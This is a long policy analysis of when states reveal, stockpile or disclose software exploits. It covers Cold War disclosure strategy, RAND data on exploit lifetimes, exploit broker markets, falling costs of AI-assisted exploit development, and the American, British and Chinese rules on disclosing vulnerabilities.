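A rival that learns of a capability may want to copy it as well as defend against it, and so may other countries. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange with Green and Long, discusses this risk of technological diffusion. The risk matters for Green and Long's theory because a rival that is slow to fix its own weakness may still be quick to copy the capability. In the submarine case, a Soviet navy that could not quiet its submarines might still have learned something about how to find American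 ones.

In *Selective Disclosure*, a report for an American defence think tank, Mahnken (2020) notes that armed forces hide technical breakthroughs partly to stop others from copying them. The United States, for example, developed its B-1 bomber openly, and the aircraft influenced the design of the Soviet Tu-160.

The risk of imitation may depend on how much a state reveals. Announcing that a navy can find submarines helps imitators much less than publishing the sonar design. This difference matters less when others have neglected a technology because they doubt it can work, since a single successful demonstration removes the doubt.

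### Making a rival spend

Mahnken is more interested in using disclosure to provoke a response. A rival that learns of a new weapon may spend heavily on countering it, and it can't spend that money on anything else. He suggests revealing capabilities that the rival considers important, that its bureaucracy will handle badly, and that will take a lot of time and money to counter. The state revealing them should also be able to move on quickly to its next capability.

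Stealth aircraft, which are very hard to detect by radar, met most of these criteria. The Soviet Union had built an enormous air defence system around radar and still spent about 15% of its military budget on air defence after intercontinental missiles arrived. American test aircraft were flying by 1977. In August 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States had a technology that changed the military balance. The F-117 attack aircraft became operational in 1983, but the Pentagon did not show it to the public until November 1988, twelve days before it displayed the B-2 bomber.

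For much of the 1980s, the Soviets knew that stealth existed but not exactly how it worked. Green and Long's 2017 essay describes an alleged American campaign to keep them from finding out, in which the United States fed Soviet intelligence misleading details. The campaign used documents obtained by French intelligence that showed what Western technology the Soviets were trying to steal. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth.

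The F-117 is also a rare documented case of a state deciding to wait. In 1986 the Air Force nearly used the aircraft to attack Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal it, and it did not take part. This decision seems to fit Axelrod and Iliev's threshold, since a raid on Libya mattered far less than a war with the Soviet Union would have.

Mahnken reports that after the F-117 entered service, the Soviet air defence budget rose by 8% a year. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to deliberate disclosure. The aircraft entered service five years before the Pentagon unveiled it, and the American press had been reporting on stealth since 1975. The Carter administration also had domestic motives for Brown's announcement. It was facing criticism in an election year for cancelling the B-1, and the stealth programme would soon need a budget too large to hide.

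A rival may spend money defending against weapons that never arrive. The Soviet Union developed the expensive MiG-25 interceptor and SA-5 missile in response to fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which the United States never deployed. Mahnken doubts that provoking such races would work as well against China, because the Soviet economy was much smaller relative to America's than China's is. Each disclosure would now need to cost China considerably more than it cost the United States.

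### A single exploit and an AI system

Green and Long developed their theory before AI systems could build serious exploits, so applying it to them is a matter of inference.

Revealing a single exploit is usually a bad idea because one patch can make it useless, and the report Schneier relayed suggests that even a hint may be enough for other people's AI agents to find the flaw. But a state might reveal an exploit for industrial equipment that the owner cannot update for years, especially if the state has other ways in. It might also reveal an exploit that it expects to lose soon. Mahnken calls this kind of demonstration a divestiture, in which a state gets some last value from a capability that is becoming less useful.

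An AI system that can produce more exploits makes each one easier to replace, and so easier to give away. Deciding whether to reveal the system itself is harder. A state that also has skilled human teams and several good models can take more risk than one that depends on a single model. To respond, a rival would have to find and fix flaws in all the software it relies on. For a rival with old software and weak AI, that would be the slow and expensive response Mahnken hopes to provoke. A rival with comparable AI could do much of the work quickly, and might make many of the revealing state's stored exploits useless. The theory therefore supports showing the system to the weaker rival and hiding it from the stronger one, which a public demonstration cannot do.

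The risk that revealing a capability will lead rivals to copy it has probably fallen, at least when a government makes only a general claim. AI companies have already announced that their models can find serious flaws, so a government that said the same would tell its rivals little. How well its system performs against heavily defended military networks is the more valuable secret.

Holmes argues that a state can often reveal what it can do while hiding the technical details. For example, it might convince a rival that it can hit ships from a certain distance without disclosing how the missile's sensors work. To demonstrate an AI system without giving away its other exploits, a state could let outside witnesses choose a newly written program, have the system break into it while they watch, and then report the flaw to the vendor. The state would lose one exploit that it had never planned to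 use. Because the program was new, the witnesses would also know that the exploit had not been stockpiled years earlier.

A state could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a secret exploit, which is a short string of characters computed from the exploit file. Nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. Once the vendor had patched the flaw, the state could release the file, and anyone could check that it matched. This would prove that the state had the exploit when it published the fingerprint, but not that an AI system had made it. Repeated demonstrations of either sort could also help a rival work out which kinds of flaws the system finds best, and so where to look in the rival's own code.

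A rival might accept all this evidence and still doubt that the system could get into the rival's own military networks. The most direct way to convince it would be to break in and leave proof, but that would risk exposing an exploit and might look like the start of an attack. So a state can probably prove that its system is strong in general, but will find it much harder to prove the specific threat that would deter a confident rival.

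Rivals can also overestimate a capability that is on display. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships of the Cold War carried their missiles and guns in plain view and looked more formidable than American ships, which stored better missiles inside the hull. Published AI test scores could mislead rivals in a similar way, because they are easy to compare but may be a poor guide to real attacks.

### Reading silence and boasting

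According to a study republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), most states conceal or exaggerate their military power, which leaves an uneven historical record. At a 1955 air show, the Soviet air force flew its few M-4 bombers past in a way that made them look like many more. Mahnken recommends that the United States sometimes hint at capabilities it does not have, to make its enemies less sure of their plans.

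Such bluffs can backfire if exposed. In 1983 and 1984 the United States tested an interceptor designed to destroy an incoming missile by colliding with it. By Mahnken's account, the test directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that the Soviets would think it had hit, but the first three attempts missed by too much for the trick to work. The Pentagon later abandoned the deception programme, in part because exposure would have damaged belief in American technological superiority.

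Officials who run weapons programmes also advertise their successes to keep their funding, and companies advertise theirs to win sales, so a boast may have nothing to do with a rival. When an AI company announces that its model is good at finding flaws, it may be addressing customers or warning defenders, but foreign governments learn about the model too.

China long hid its new weapons to avoid provoking a concerted response, then began to display them, parading two new missiles in 2015. An observer who judged only by the parades would have thought Chinese power began growing later than it did. Mahnken adds that a state that has a record of hiding weapons and later revealing them may gain a reputation for having more in reserve, which could deter adversaries even when it reveals nothing.

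A state that wants a capability to work will find it hard to keep it totally secret. In the 1860s, the French army developed an early machine gun in such secrecy that it had little chance to learn how to use the weapon, which made little difference in the war with Prussia. An AI system can practise on copies of a target's software without anyone outside noticing, so it may avoid much of this problem. States have most reason to hide capabilities that are both unique and easy to counter, so observers can infer least from silence about those.

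## Exploit arsenals, leaks and market prices

Both the timing models and Green and Long's theory depend on how long a secret capability lasts and how hard it is to replace. Holders of exploits rarely publish data on either. The best public estimates come from one private collection, which its owners let outside researchers study in the 2010s. Leaks and advertised prices add some evidence.

### A private arsenal

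Ablon and Andy Bogart obtained the data for the 2017 RAND study through a research contact. The exploits belonged to a private group that finds flaws and builds exploits. Ablon and Bogart call the group BUSBY to protect its anonymity. They treat its collection as a stand-in for a state's arsenal because some of its researchers had worked for governments and governments use many of its products. The collection contained 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Another 20 to 30 were too operationally sensitive for RAND to see, and these may have been among the most valuable.

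The flaws BUSBY found took an average of 6.9 years after discovery to become public, with an uncertainty range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted about a year and a half or less, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no feature that predicted a long life, whether the type of flaw, the platform or open source code, though the sample may have been too small to show one. A holder of several exploits would therefore have had little idea which to save.

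Some exploits also fell between alive and dead. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if the vendor has stopped maintaining the software and will never fix it. Other flaws remain only in older versions because a routine rewrite removed them from the latest one. Exploits for these flaws are useless against a target that updates promptly but may still work against a factory running ten-year-old software.

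If the risk of loss is constant, an exploit with an average life of 6.9 years has about an 87% chance of lasting another year. Axelrod and Iliev's equation can then be used to work out when to attack. If the stakes are again set by the die with faces worth 1 to 32, and using the exploit halves its chance of survival, the holder should attack only when the stakes are 16 or 32, or in about one year out of three. Flaws that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, so their yearly chance of survival is about 49%. The holder should use those whenever the stakes are at least 4, or in two years out of three. A state that buys its exploits may therefore have much less reason to save them than one that finds its own.

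This calculation probably understates how long an unused exploit lasts. Ablon and Bogart compared exploits by their technical features, not by whether a customer had used them in an attack. If some became public because a victim noticed an attack, those exploits lowered the 6.9-year average, and unused ones would last longer.

BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Almost a third of exploits took a week or less, and only 10% took more than 90 days, although the slowest took 955. So even before AI, a group that already had a suitable flaw could often replace a lost exploit within a month. Ablon and Bogart conclude that most of an exploit's price reflects its value and scarcity, not the labour of building it.

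They also report that, according to researchers, some private flaws "gather dust" because they have no practical use and reporting them to the vendor would be slow and difficult. An outsider who found such a flaw in a state's arsenal could easily assume the state was saving it for a war. Even with a complete inventory, an observer could not distinguish the exploits being saved from those the state had forgotten.

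### How often others find the same flaw

Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of an exploit stockpile in a year. The figure was under 1% for 90 days and 40% for the whole 14 years studied. Which figure applies to a holder depends on how often it checks its stockpile and discards the exploits that others have found. After 14 years, a holder that never checked could be relying on a stockpile in which two out of five exploits were already public.

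*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap. It examined 2,649 flaws in four widely used products and counted those that more than one party had discovered.

| Product | Flaws in sample | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,739 | 108 | 6.2% |
| Firefox | 473 | 81 | 17.1% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 85 | 2 | 2.4% |
| All four | 2,649 | 268 | 10.1% |

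They put the general rate at 10–15%, compared with earlier estimates of 1–6%. The OpenSSL figure is based on only two duplicates, so it is weak evidence that OpenSSL is different.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Ablon and Bogart started with secret flaws and asked how many later became public. Herr and colleagues started with flaws already on record and asked how many had more than one finder. People who report flaws often examine the same popular products with similar tools, so they are likely to find the same flaws. A professional exploit developer may look elsewhere, or manually find flaws that automated testing tends to miss.

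The method can also miss some overlap. Once a vendor fixes a reported flaw, nobody has much reason to look for it again, so the count leaves out people who would have found it later if it had stayed secret. For both reasons, the 10–15% figure is not the share of a stockpile that a state should expect to lose each year.

Neither team could measure whether a rival secretly holds the same flaw, which is what a state most wants to know. Ablon and Bogart used public disclosure as a substitute and admit that the assumption behind it is weak. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that this substitute may overstate how often rivals hold the same flaws, because American and foreign agencies have different needs and may search different software. It may also understate how often they do, because a rival agency that finds a flaw will normally keep it secret.

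AI could make both sets of figures out of date. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that AI is changing which types of flaws people discover and how quickly they discover them. The overlap in the RAND data may have been low because secret and public researchers used different methods. If intelligence agencies, vendors and bounty hunters all search the same code with similar models, they are more likely to find the same flaws.

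### When an arsenal leaks

Rediscovery usually compromises one exploit at a time, but a theft can expose a whole arsenal. Clary notes that the RAND figures exclude this risk, although it makes stockpiling more dangerous. The RAND study appeared days after WikiLeaks published material about the CIA's stockpile, and while a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers was releasing hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

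In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used it for more than five years. Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. In June another attack, NotPetya, spread partly through EternalBlue and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate.

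The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for years, rather than saving it, and did not lose it. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, that means the exploit had both high stealth and high persistence, so its holder would lose little by attacking often. The leak is therefore better evidence of the risks of keeping a flaw open than of restraint. Most of the harm fell on other people, as in Moore and colleagues' model when a state leaves its own citizens exposed, except that here many of the victims lived abroad.

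Vendors can patch the flaws that a stolen arsenal exploits, but a thief who copied an AI system that makes exploits, along with its supporting software, could go on finding new flaws. The original holder would still have its own copy but would lose its exclusive advantage. Keeping such a system on a few well-guarded computers would reduce the risk of theft but limit how many people could use it.

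### How the market prices secrecy

Many states buy exploits instead of building them. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), written for the Atlantic Council, describes this trade from interviews with about thirty people, including sellers, researchers and current or former officials. A researcher without government contacts usually sells to a broker, and the exploit may pass through several brokers before it reaches an intelligence agency or military.

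Each middleman adds to the price. A former official in the White House's cyber office told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who doesn't know the market might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and the final customer might pay between $750,000 and $1 million. The buyer often doesn't know who found the flaw, and the finder doesn't know how many governments have bought it. Part of the mark-up pays for contacts, which are scarce because everyone involved is secretive.

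Buyers also generally cannot inspect an exploit before they purchase it, and it may lose value the longer it stays on sale, according to *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), an essay from a security firm. Some government buyers require independent tests of how reliably an exploit works. DeSombre Bernsen points out that testing gives the software vendor more time to find and patch the flaw, and that the tester may be a competitor who could steal the seller's methods.

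An exclusive sale costs more because the seller gives up the chance to sell the same exploit to others. The buyer is also under less of the pressure Smeets describes to use the exploit before another client makes it useless. But exclusivity is difficult to enforce. If someone else has the same exploit, the seller can say that the other party found the flaw independently, and the buyer has no way to check. Some American agencies are so possessive that their suppliers avoid selling even unrelated products to other agencies.

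A buyer can also pay in instalments that stop if the vendor patches the flaw. Suppose the buyer agrees to pay $1 million in four equal payments, three months apart, starting on delivery. If the flaw has an 87% chance of going unpatched for a year, the seller can expect about $950,000. The expected amount falls to about $780,000 at the 49% chance for flaws that BUSBY bought, and to about $670,000 at 30%. The seller bears the risk that the secret will get out, and the difference between each amount and $1 million is the expected loss from that risk.

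A contract that pays in instalments gives the seller a reason to keep the exploit secret, since reselling it could forfeit the remaining payments. It also makes early use somewhat cheaper for the buyer, because if an attack leads the vendor to patch the flaw, the buyer loses the exploit but stops paying for it.

Other buyers pay for a supply of exploits rather than a particular one. Some companies charge a flat fee for a year's access to everything they find. According to suppliers DeSombre Bernsen interviewed, some government customers used to buy a company's entire catalogue so that nobody could tell which exploit they wanted, though rising prices have probably made this less common. Buying the whole catalogue also hid what those customers were targeting.

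Less skilled governments may buy a complete spyware service, such as Pegasus from the Israeli company NSO Group. The supplier combines exploits with the other software needed for spying and guarantees to maintain the product for a set time. The customer therefore loses little if one exploit stops working, and has much less reason to save the spyware for important targets. The supplier has to keep spare exploits or find new ones quickly, and may hold back its best exploits.

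Public price lists record brokers' offers rather than completed sales. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites prices that Crowdfense advertised in 2024: $5–7 million for an iPhone exploit, up to $5 million for Android, $3–5 million for WhatsApp or iMessage, up to $3.5 million for Safari and up to $3 million for Chrome. The highest figures apply to exclusive, reliable exploits that require no action by the victim, and a seller might get much less. A broker may also advertise a large sum mainly to attract researchers.

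Google pays up to $250,000 to anyone who reports a complete attack on Chrome. The top offer from Crowdfense, a broker, was twelve times as much, which suggests that secrecy is valuable. But the broker's customers are also paying for an exploit that works reliably on real targets without alerting them, while Google only needs enough evidence to fix the flaw. Some researchers will refuse the larger sum because they want the flaw fixed or don't trust the buyers.

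### American and Chinese supply

The American market rewards suppliers for producing rare, highly reliable exploits. DeSombre Bernsen estimates that an exploit for a widely used product may take six to eighteen months of full-time work. BUSBY's figure of 22 days is much shorter, but it counts only the time after a flaw has been found. Attackers now also often need to chain several exploits, because modern systems have several layers of protection.

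Small suppliers may depend on one or two sales a year, and a single faulty exploit could bankrupt them. Because they also struggle with security clearances and government paperwork, much of the money goes to large defence contractors, who pass the difficult work back to small firms and individual researchers. An agency that has waited a year and paid a million dollars for an exploit has good reason to use it sparingly, because it may not be able to buy another.

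China's government, by contrast, contracts out hacking operations as well as the tools, spreads the work among many organisations and uses shorter contracts. DeSombre Bernsen finds that China's domestic supply of skilled people is far larger than America's. Chinese operators also keep using an exploit after the flaw is public, against targets that haven't installed the patch.

A cheap and steady supply of exploits may help explain the everyday Chinese espionage that puzzled Axelrod and Iliev. Attackers with such a supply would behave the same way even if each exploit would have lasted for years unused.

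The evidence is better on the American side. The sellers and officials whom DeSombre Bernsen interviewed came largely from the United States and its intelligence allies, while the information on China came from outside specialists. DeSombre Bernsen acknowledges that many interviewees were personal contacts from the industry and that the findings are probably only part of the truth. The small group of sellers who agreed to talk may not represent the business, because the most successful sellers have little reason to give interviews.

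### Has AI made exploits cheaper?

In the earlier die example, an exploit lost about half its value when its chance of lasting the year fell from 90% to 30%, so a buyer should pay about half as much. A buyer that can make a replacement should pay hardly more than it would cost to make. Reports from 2026 provide strong evidence that AI has reduced the cost of making exploits, some evidence that exploit lifetimes are falling, and very little evidence about prices.

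The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes the clearest case, a complete attack on Chrome. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at the security firm XBOW, built it in six days by directing AI agents that ran a publicly available OpenAI model. The attack used three previously unknown flaws, and a victim only had to load a web page. The AI usage cost about $40,000, and Google paid the full $250,000 reward.

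Dolan-Gavitt estimated that before language models, such an attack would have taken a team of four six to nine months. The six days followed months of preparation, and XBOW's first complete Chrome attack had taken two months. People still chose the targets, questioned the agents' results and decided which flaws to combine.

XBOW also ran into rediscovery when it learned that Google already knew about one of the flaws used in a version of the attack. The team had prepared alternatives, so it swapped in another flaw and carried on. In this one case of AI-assisted work, an individual flaw had a shorter useful life and was easy to replace, which together favour early use.

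Finding a single flaw can now cost very little. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes how the security company tested whether seven AI models could find one critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs a web page's code. Eight months earlier, the best model had run for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. In the latest test, a model found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. But Xint knew there was a flaw to find, so the $4.24 probably leaves out the cost of searches that turn up nothing.

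The figures for Chrome range from a few dollars to a few million because they pay for different things.

| What the money pays for | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one serious flaw | $4.24 | AI cost in Xint's test |
| Building a complete attack | About $40,000 | AI charges reported by XBOW |
| Reporting a complete attack to Google | Up to $250,000 | Reward, which XBOW received in full |
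| Selling an exclusive exploit to a broker | Up to $3 million | Crowdfense's 2024 offer |

Pesoli and colleagues argue that people often confuse these products. An AI system may produce thousands of suspected flaws cheaply, but someone still has to find out which are real. They express the cost of a confirmed flaw as

(cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) ÷ (number of reports × share that are real)

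Suppose a model generates 1,000 reports at $4 each, an expert spends $100 checking each one, and 5% are real. Each confirmed flaw then costs $104,000 ÷ 50 = $2,080. If the model became free, the cost would fall only to $2,000, because nearly all the money goes to checking. This example describes defenders' work, but an attacker also has to check the reports and then build a reliable exploit. The argument weakens as AI takes over the checking too, and XBOW's agents already tested their own ideas and drafted exploits.

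Besides production costs, Pesoli and colleagues list scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk, the buyer's need and the available alternatives as influences on an exploit's price. A buyer with one urgent target may still pay millions for a working attack on it, even if AI has made flaws in most other software cheap.

Alternatives to zero-days are becoming cheaper. Anyday Security (2026), in *“No Public PoC” Is Dead*, gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, the public advisories and patches for hundreds of fixed flaws in browsers and operating systems. The model at least crashed the software in more than 200 cases, and it built working exploits for some of the flaws at a median cost of $25.42. These exploits work only against targets that haven't installed the patch, but many haven't, and an attacker who can use these exploits on them can save its zero-days for targets that update promptly. Cheap exploits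 for old flaws could therefore reduce the use of zero-days without anyone deciding to stockpile them.

There is less evidence about how long exploits now last. d'Antoine proposes the term "half-day" for an exploit that the vendor doesn't yet know about but that attacks software AI systems are searching heavily. Buyers should assume it won't last long, because someone else's model may find the flaw at any time. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026 alone, 271 of which Claude Mythos Preview had identified for one release. Fixing that many flaws must have increased the risk to any secret Firefox exploits. But outsiders don't know how many of those flaws attackers already held, so these figures can't be used to update RAND's figure of 6.9 years.

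A half-day carries another risk if the seller found it through a hosted AI service, because the company that runs the service may learn of the flaw too. A buyer can't easily check whether this happened. d'Antoine asks what an exploit is worth if an adversary owns the tool used to find it. Buyers who care about secrecy may come to pay more for exploits that people found by hand or with a private model.

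AI might also make some exploits more expensive. In *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, Ofonagoro (2026) reports cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that software companies could use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Governments that depend on commercial hacking tools would then compete for fewer flaws. If that happened, exploits for well-maintained phones might become scarcer and more expensive, while those for neglected software might become almost worthless. d'Antoine expects the market to swing quickly between oversupply and shortage.

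Broker offers from 2024 can't settle the matter because they came before these AI results, and recent advertisements on criminal forums can't settle it either. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a study by the security company BI.ZONE of exploits advertised between January and October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers and the website software WordPress for 15%. Some deals closed in under six hours, and buyers may have hurried because they expected the exploits to stop working soon. But without similar figures from earlier years, the speed may have nothing to do with AI. Only a quarter of the sellers claimed that their exploits worked on current versions, and the researchers offered no independent confirmation of what the exploits could do.

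The market is also likely to become a worse guide to what states can do. A government that builds good exploits with its own AI has less need to buy them, so its purchases may fall as its capability grows. Brokers who lose their best customer this way might wrongly conclude that demand for exploits is falling.

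## Government rules for disclosing or keeping vulnerabilities

A government that keeps a software flaw secret may leave its own hospitals, banks and ministries exposed. The United States, Britain and China all have rules for handling such flaws. The American and British rules favor getting flaws fixed, while the Chinese rule gives the state early notice of them. All three let the government keep some flaws secret for use in attacks.

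The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose or keep a flaw. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in the flaw. The process dates from 2010, but agencies largely ignored it at first. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, recalls in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that until 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, and it did so internally. The government revealed the process in 2014, when it denied a news report that the NSA had known for two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software.

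### How the American process works

Under the current charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), agencies should disclose a newly discovered flaw unless they can show an overriding intelligence, law enforcement or national security interest in using it.

An agency that learns of a flaw, whether from its own staff, a contractor or a foreign partner, sends a description to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work. If the agencies disagree, experts argue the case and the board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal.

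The board includes the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the White House budget office, and the departments of Defense, Justice, State, Homeland Security, Energy, Treasury and Commerce. It has no members from companies or hospitals. The Defense Department's representatives include the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, so some of the members voting on a flaw may want to use it in attacks.

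If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the submitting agency has seven business days to do so. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year until it chooses disclosure or the flaw becomes public. When an agency learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a secret flaw, the board has one business day to decide again. The board can also choose to warn only selected organisations, limit how agencies use the flaw, or alert the vendor by unspecified "indirect means".

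Zero Day reports that some flaws never reach a vote because the process exempts those an agency bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a similar understanding. The agency only has to report them to the board's chair and tell the other members how many there are. Sellers ask for such agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers. So the exemption covers the flaws that other buyers are most likely to hold, and those flaws have the strongest case for repair.

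### One flaw before the board

Suppose an NSA analyst finds the login flaw from the first section, caused by a missing limit on the length of a user name. About 40,000 organisations use the product, including American hospitals and a hostile state's foreign ministry.

The charter's first criteria concern defence. The product is widely used and an attacker needs no password, and both facts favour disclosure. The board must then estimate how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and judge whether the vendor will write a patch and whether enough customers will install it.

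The CIA would answer that the flaw lets it read the ministry's email. Under the charter, the board then considers whether agencies could get the same intelligence another way. The flaw adds little if they already have a source inside the ministry, but the case for keeping it secret is strong if it is the only way in. The last two groups of criteria are about the government's relationships. The vendor might stop cooperating with the government if it learned that officials had hidden the flaw, and allies who use the product might be angry.

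No formula turns these answers into a decision. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and used to work at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to gauge the risk from a flaw in its code. The company may know its direct customers, but it can't see how many other companies have built the code into medical devices or cash machines.

The board's decision can depend most on how likely it thinks criminals are to use the flaw, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a criminal campaign using the flaw would cost Americans $400 million, and the board estimates a 5% chance of such a campaign in the next year. The expected harm from keeping the flaw secret is then $20 million. If AI has raised the chance to 30%, the expected harm is $120 million. A board that values access to the ministry's email at $50 million a year should keep the flaw secret in the first case and disclose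 it in the second.

Written testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives officials reason to think the chance is rising. The witness expected that attackers were already using more zero-days developed with AI than the public knew about.

The board could reach the opposite decision about a different product. If the vendor had gone out of business and almost all the remaining users were in the hostile state, disclosing the flaw would not lead to a patch and would protect few Americans. The board would probably keep the flaw secret even if someone else was likely to find it.

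### What the 2023 figures leave out

In the 2023 fiscal year, agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were first submissions. The other 10 had been submitted in earlier years, so the board had previously decided to keep them.

Calculating the disclosure rate also requires the number of flaws the board kept, which is secret. If the board kept 3 new flaws that year, it disclosed 29 of 32 first submissions, or 91%. The rate would be 50% if it kept 29 and 22% if it kept 100. The published figures are consistent with all three rates. The government has previously said it discloses more than 90% of the flaws that go through review, but it gave no counts to support this.

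The 10 reconsidered flaws are weak evidence that the board disclosed a smaller share that year than the government's older claim of 90%. If the stockpile stayed the same size, the board must have kept at least 10 new flaws to replace them, so it disclosed at most 29 of 39 first submissions, or 74%. But the stockpile may have been shrinking, or the 90% may have included flaws that the board disclosed only after keeping them for years.

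The same 10 flaws are weak evidence of the stockpile's size. If the board releases a tenth of its kept flaws in a typical year, it held about 100, and if it releases half, it held about 20. Fortune (2016) reported that Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, had estimated from interviews, public documents and budgets that the NSA held only dozens. The new figures are compatible with that estimate but can't confirm it. They also leave out the exempt flaws and count every flaw equally, whether it is a bug in an obscure printer or a way into every iPhone.

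The figures also do not show how much safer anyone became. The law requires the government to publish how many of the disclosed flaws vendors then patched, but ODNI said the intelligence agencies do not collect this information. The requirement goes back to 2018, but by early 2025 the government had published figures only for 2023, and it seems to have published no later figures.

In *To Patch or Not to Patch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Kenway and Garcia (2021) had already complained about the lack of accountability and public trust two years before the period these figures cover. Only the reporting duty is law, so a president can change the rest of the process without a vote in Congress. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default.

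### The case for each choice

When the White House published the charter in 2017, it argued that the government needs to preserve some capability against extremely capable opponents who might otherwise go undetected. An agency that gives up its only way into an enemy's missile command may not find another. Its rivals give up nothing in return, and low rediscovery rates in older studies suggest they mostly hold different flaws. An article in Lawfare argues that if nobody deploys the patch, the government has lost intelligence by disclosing the flaw and gained no security. Disclosure may even help attackers, since a patch shows them where to look.

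Supporters of disclosure argue that a flaw in a common product endangers millions of people, and the government can't warn them without giving away the secret. The secret can also get out all at once, as it did with EternalBlue. The agency gets its intelligence now, while the damage comes later and falls mostly on others, so even a conscientious board will tend to keep too many flaws secret. AI strengthens this case by making those flaws easier for others to rediscover and easier for the agency to replace.

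Much of the disagreement over disclosure depends on how many usable flaws a product contains. Fixing one flaw makes a real difference if there are ten, but very little if there are a thousand. Mozilla's 423 security fixes in one month suggest that popular software has held many more flaws than people had found, which makes any single disclosure less valuable. They also show that vendors can now remove hundreds of flaws at a time. In a product being fixed at this rate, the few flaws a government keeps secret could be among the last ways in, and disclosing them would then do far more good than it used to.

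### Britain

According to IBTimes UK's *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under Trump... for now*, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, keeps some zero-days to use in attacks, as the NSA does. In 2018, GCHQ published an outline of its own equities process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw. The default is again to disclose, and officials review the flaws they keep at least once a year.

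Britain differs mainly in who decides. Experts from the intelligence agencies consider a flaw first, and the hardest cases go to a committee chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm. An official responsible for defence therefore has the final say on those cases, but that official works for the same organisation as GCHQ's own hackers. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, an independent watchdog, oversees the process.

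### China's reporting rule

The American and British processes deal with flaws the government already has, while China's 2021 rule on software vulnerabilities brings the government flaws that other people find. According to *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by Recorded Future, a company that sells threat intelligence, anyone who discovers a flaw must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days and may not disclose it to foreigners.

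The rule's two-day deadline applies only to companies that provide a product, and its ban on telling foreigners about a flaw has an exception for telling the product's maker, so a Chinese researcher can still report a Windows flaw to Microsoft. Even so, the ministry will often learn of a flaw before a patch exists.

The industry ministry is not an intelligence agency, but Recorded Future points to several routes by which flaws could reach one. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, runs a separate national database that rewards contributors with money, certificates and better access to government contracts. A growing network of universities, laboratories and security firms supplies the database. Other Chinese laws oblige companies to support state security, and large firms such as Huawei and Qihoo 360 pass flaws directly to the government. Leaked files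 show that the contractor i-SOON sold hacking services to government customers while also working for larger security firms.

This is good evidence that Chinese intelligence officers can see many flaws early, but weaker evidence about the 2021 rule, because Recorded Future does not trace any particular flaw from a compulsory report to an attack.

### Is China stockpiling?

Recorded Future infers that China is stockpiling vulnerabilities for a crisis. The number of zero-day attacks it attributes to China fell from twelve in 2023 to five in 2024. Chinese organisations are also reporting fewer flaws to vendors and the public, even though more organisations are looking for them. Chinese hacking contests have become more secretive. The Tianfu Cup did not take place publicly in 2024, and the Matrix Cup offered $2.75 million in prizes that year but released almost nothing about the winning exploits.

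The attack counts are the weakest part of this argument. Recorded Future had counted ten Chinese zero-days in 2025 before the year was over, twice as many as in all of 2024. The drop from twelve to five could also be chance. If 17 attacks fall at random across two equally likely years, a split at least that uneven happens about one time in seven. The trend would also disappear if analysts had missed a few attacks or blamed them on someone else, and Recorded Future acknowledges that limited visibility may explain part of the decline.

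Chinese operators may also have needed fewer zero-days, since older flaws still work against the many organisations that patch slowly, as Recorded Future notes. That would leave more zero-days unused even if no one was saving them for a future war.

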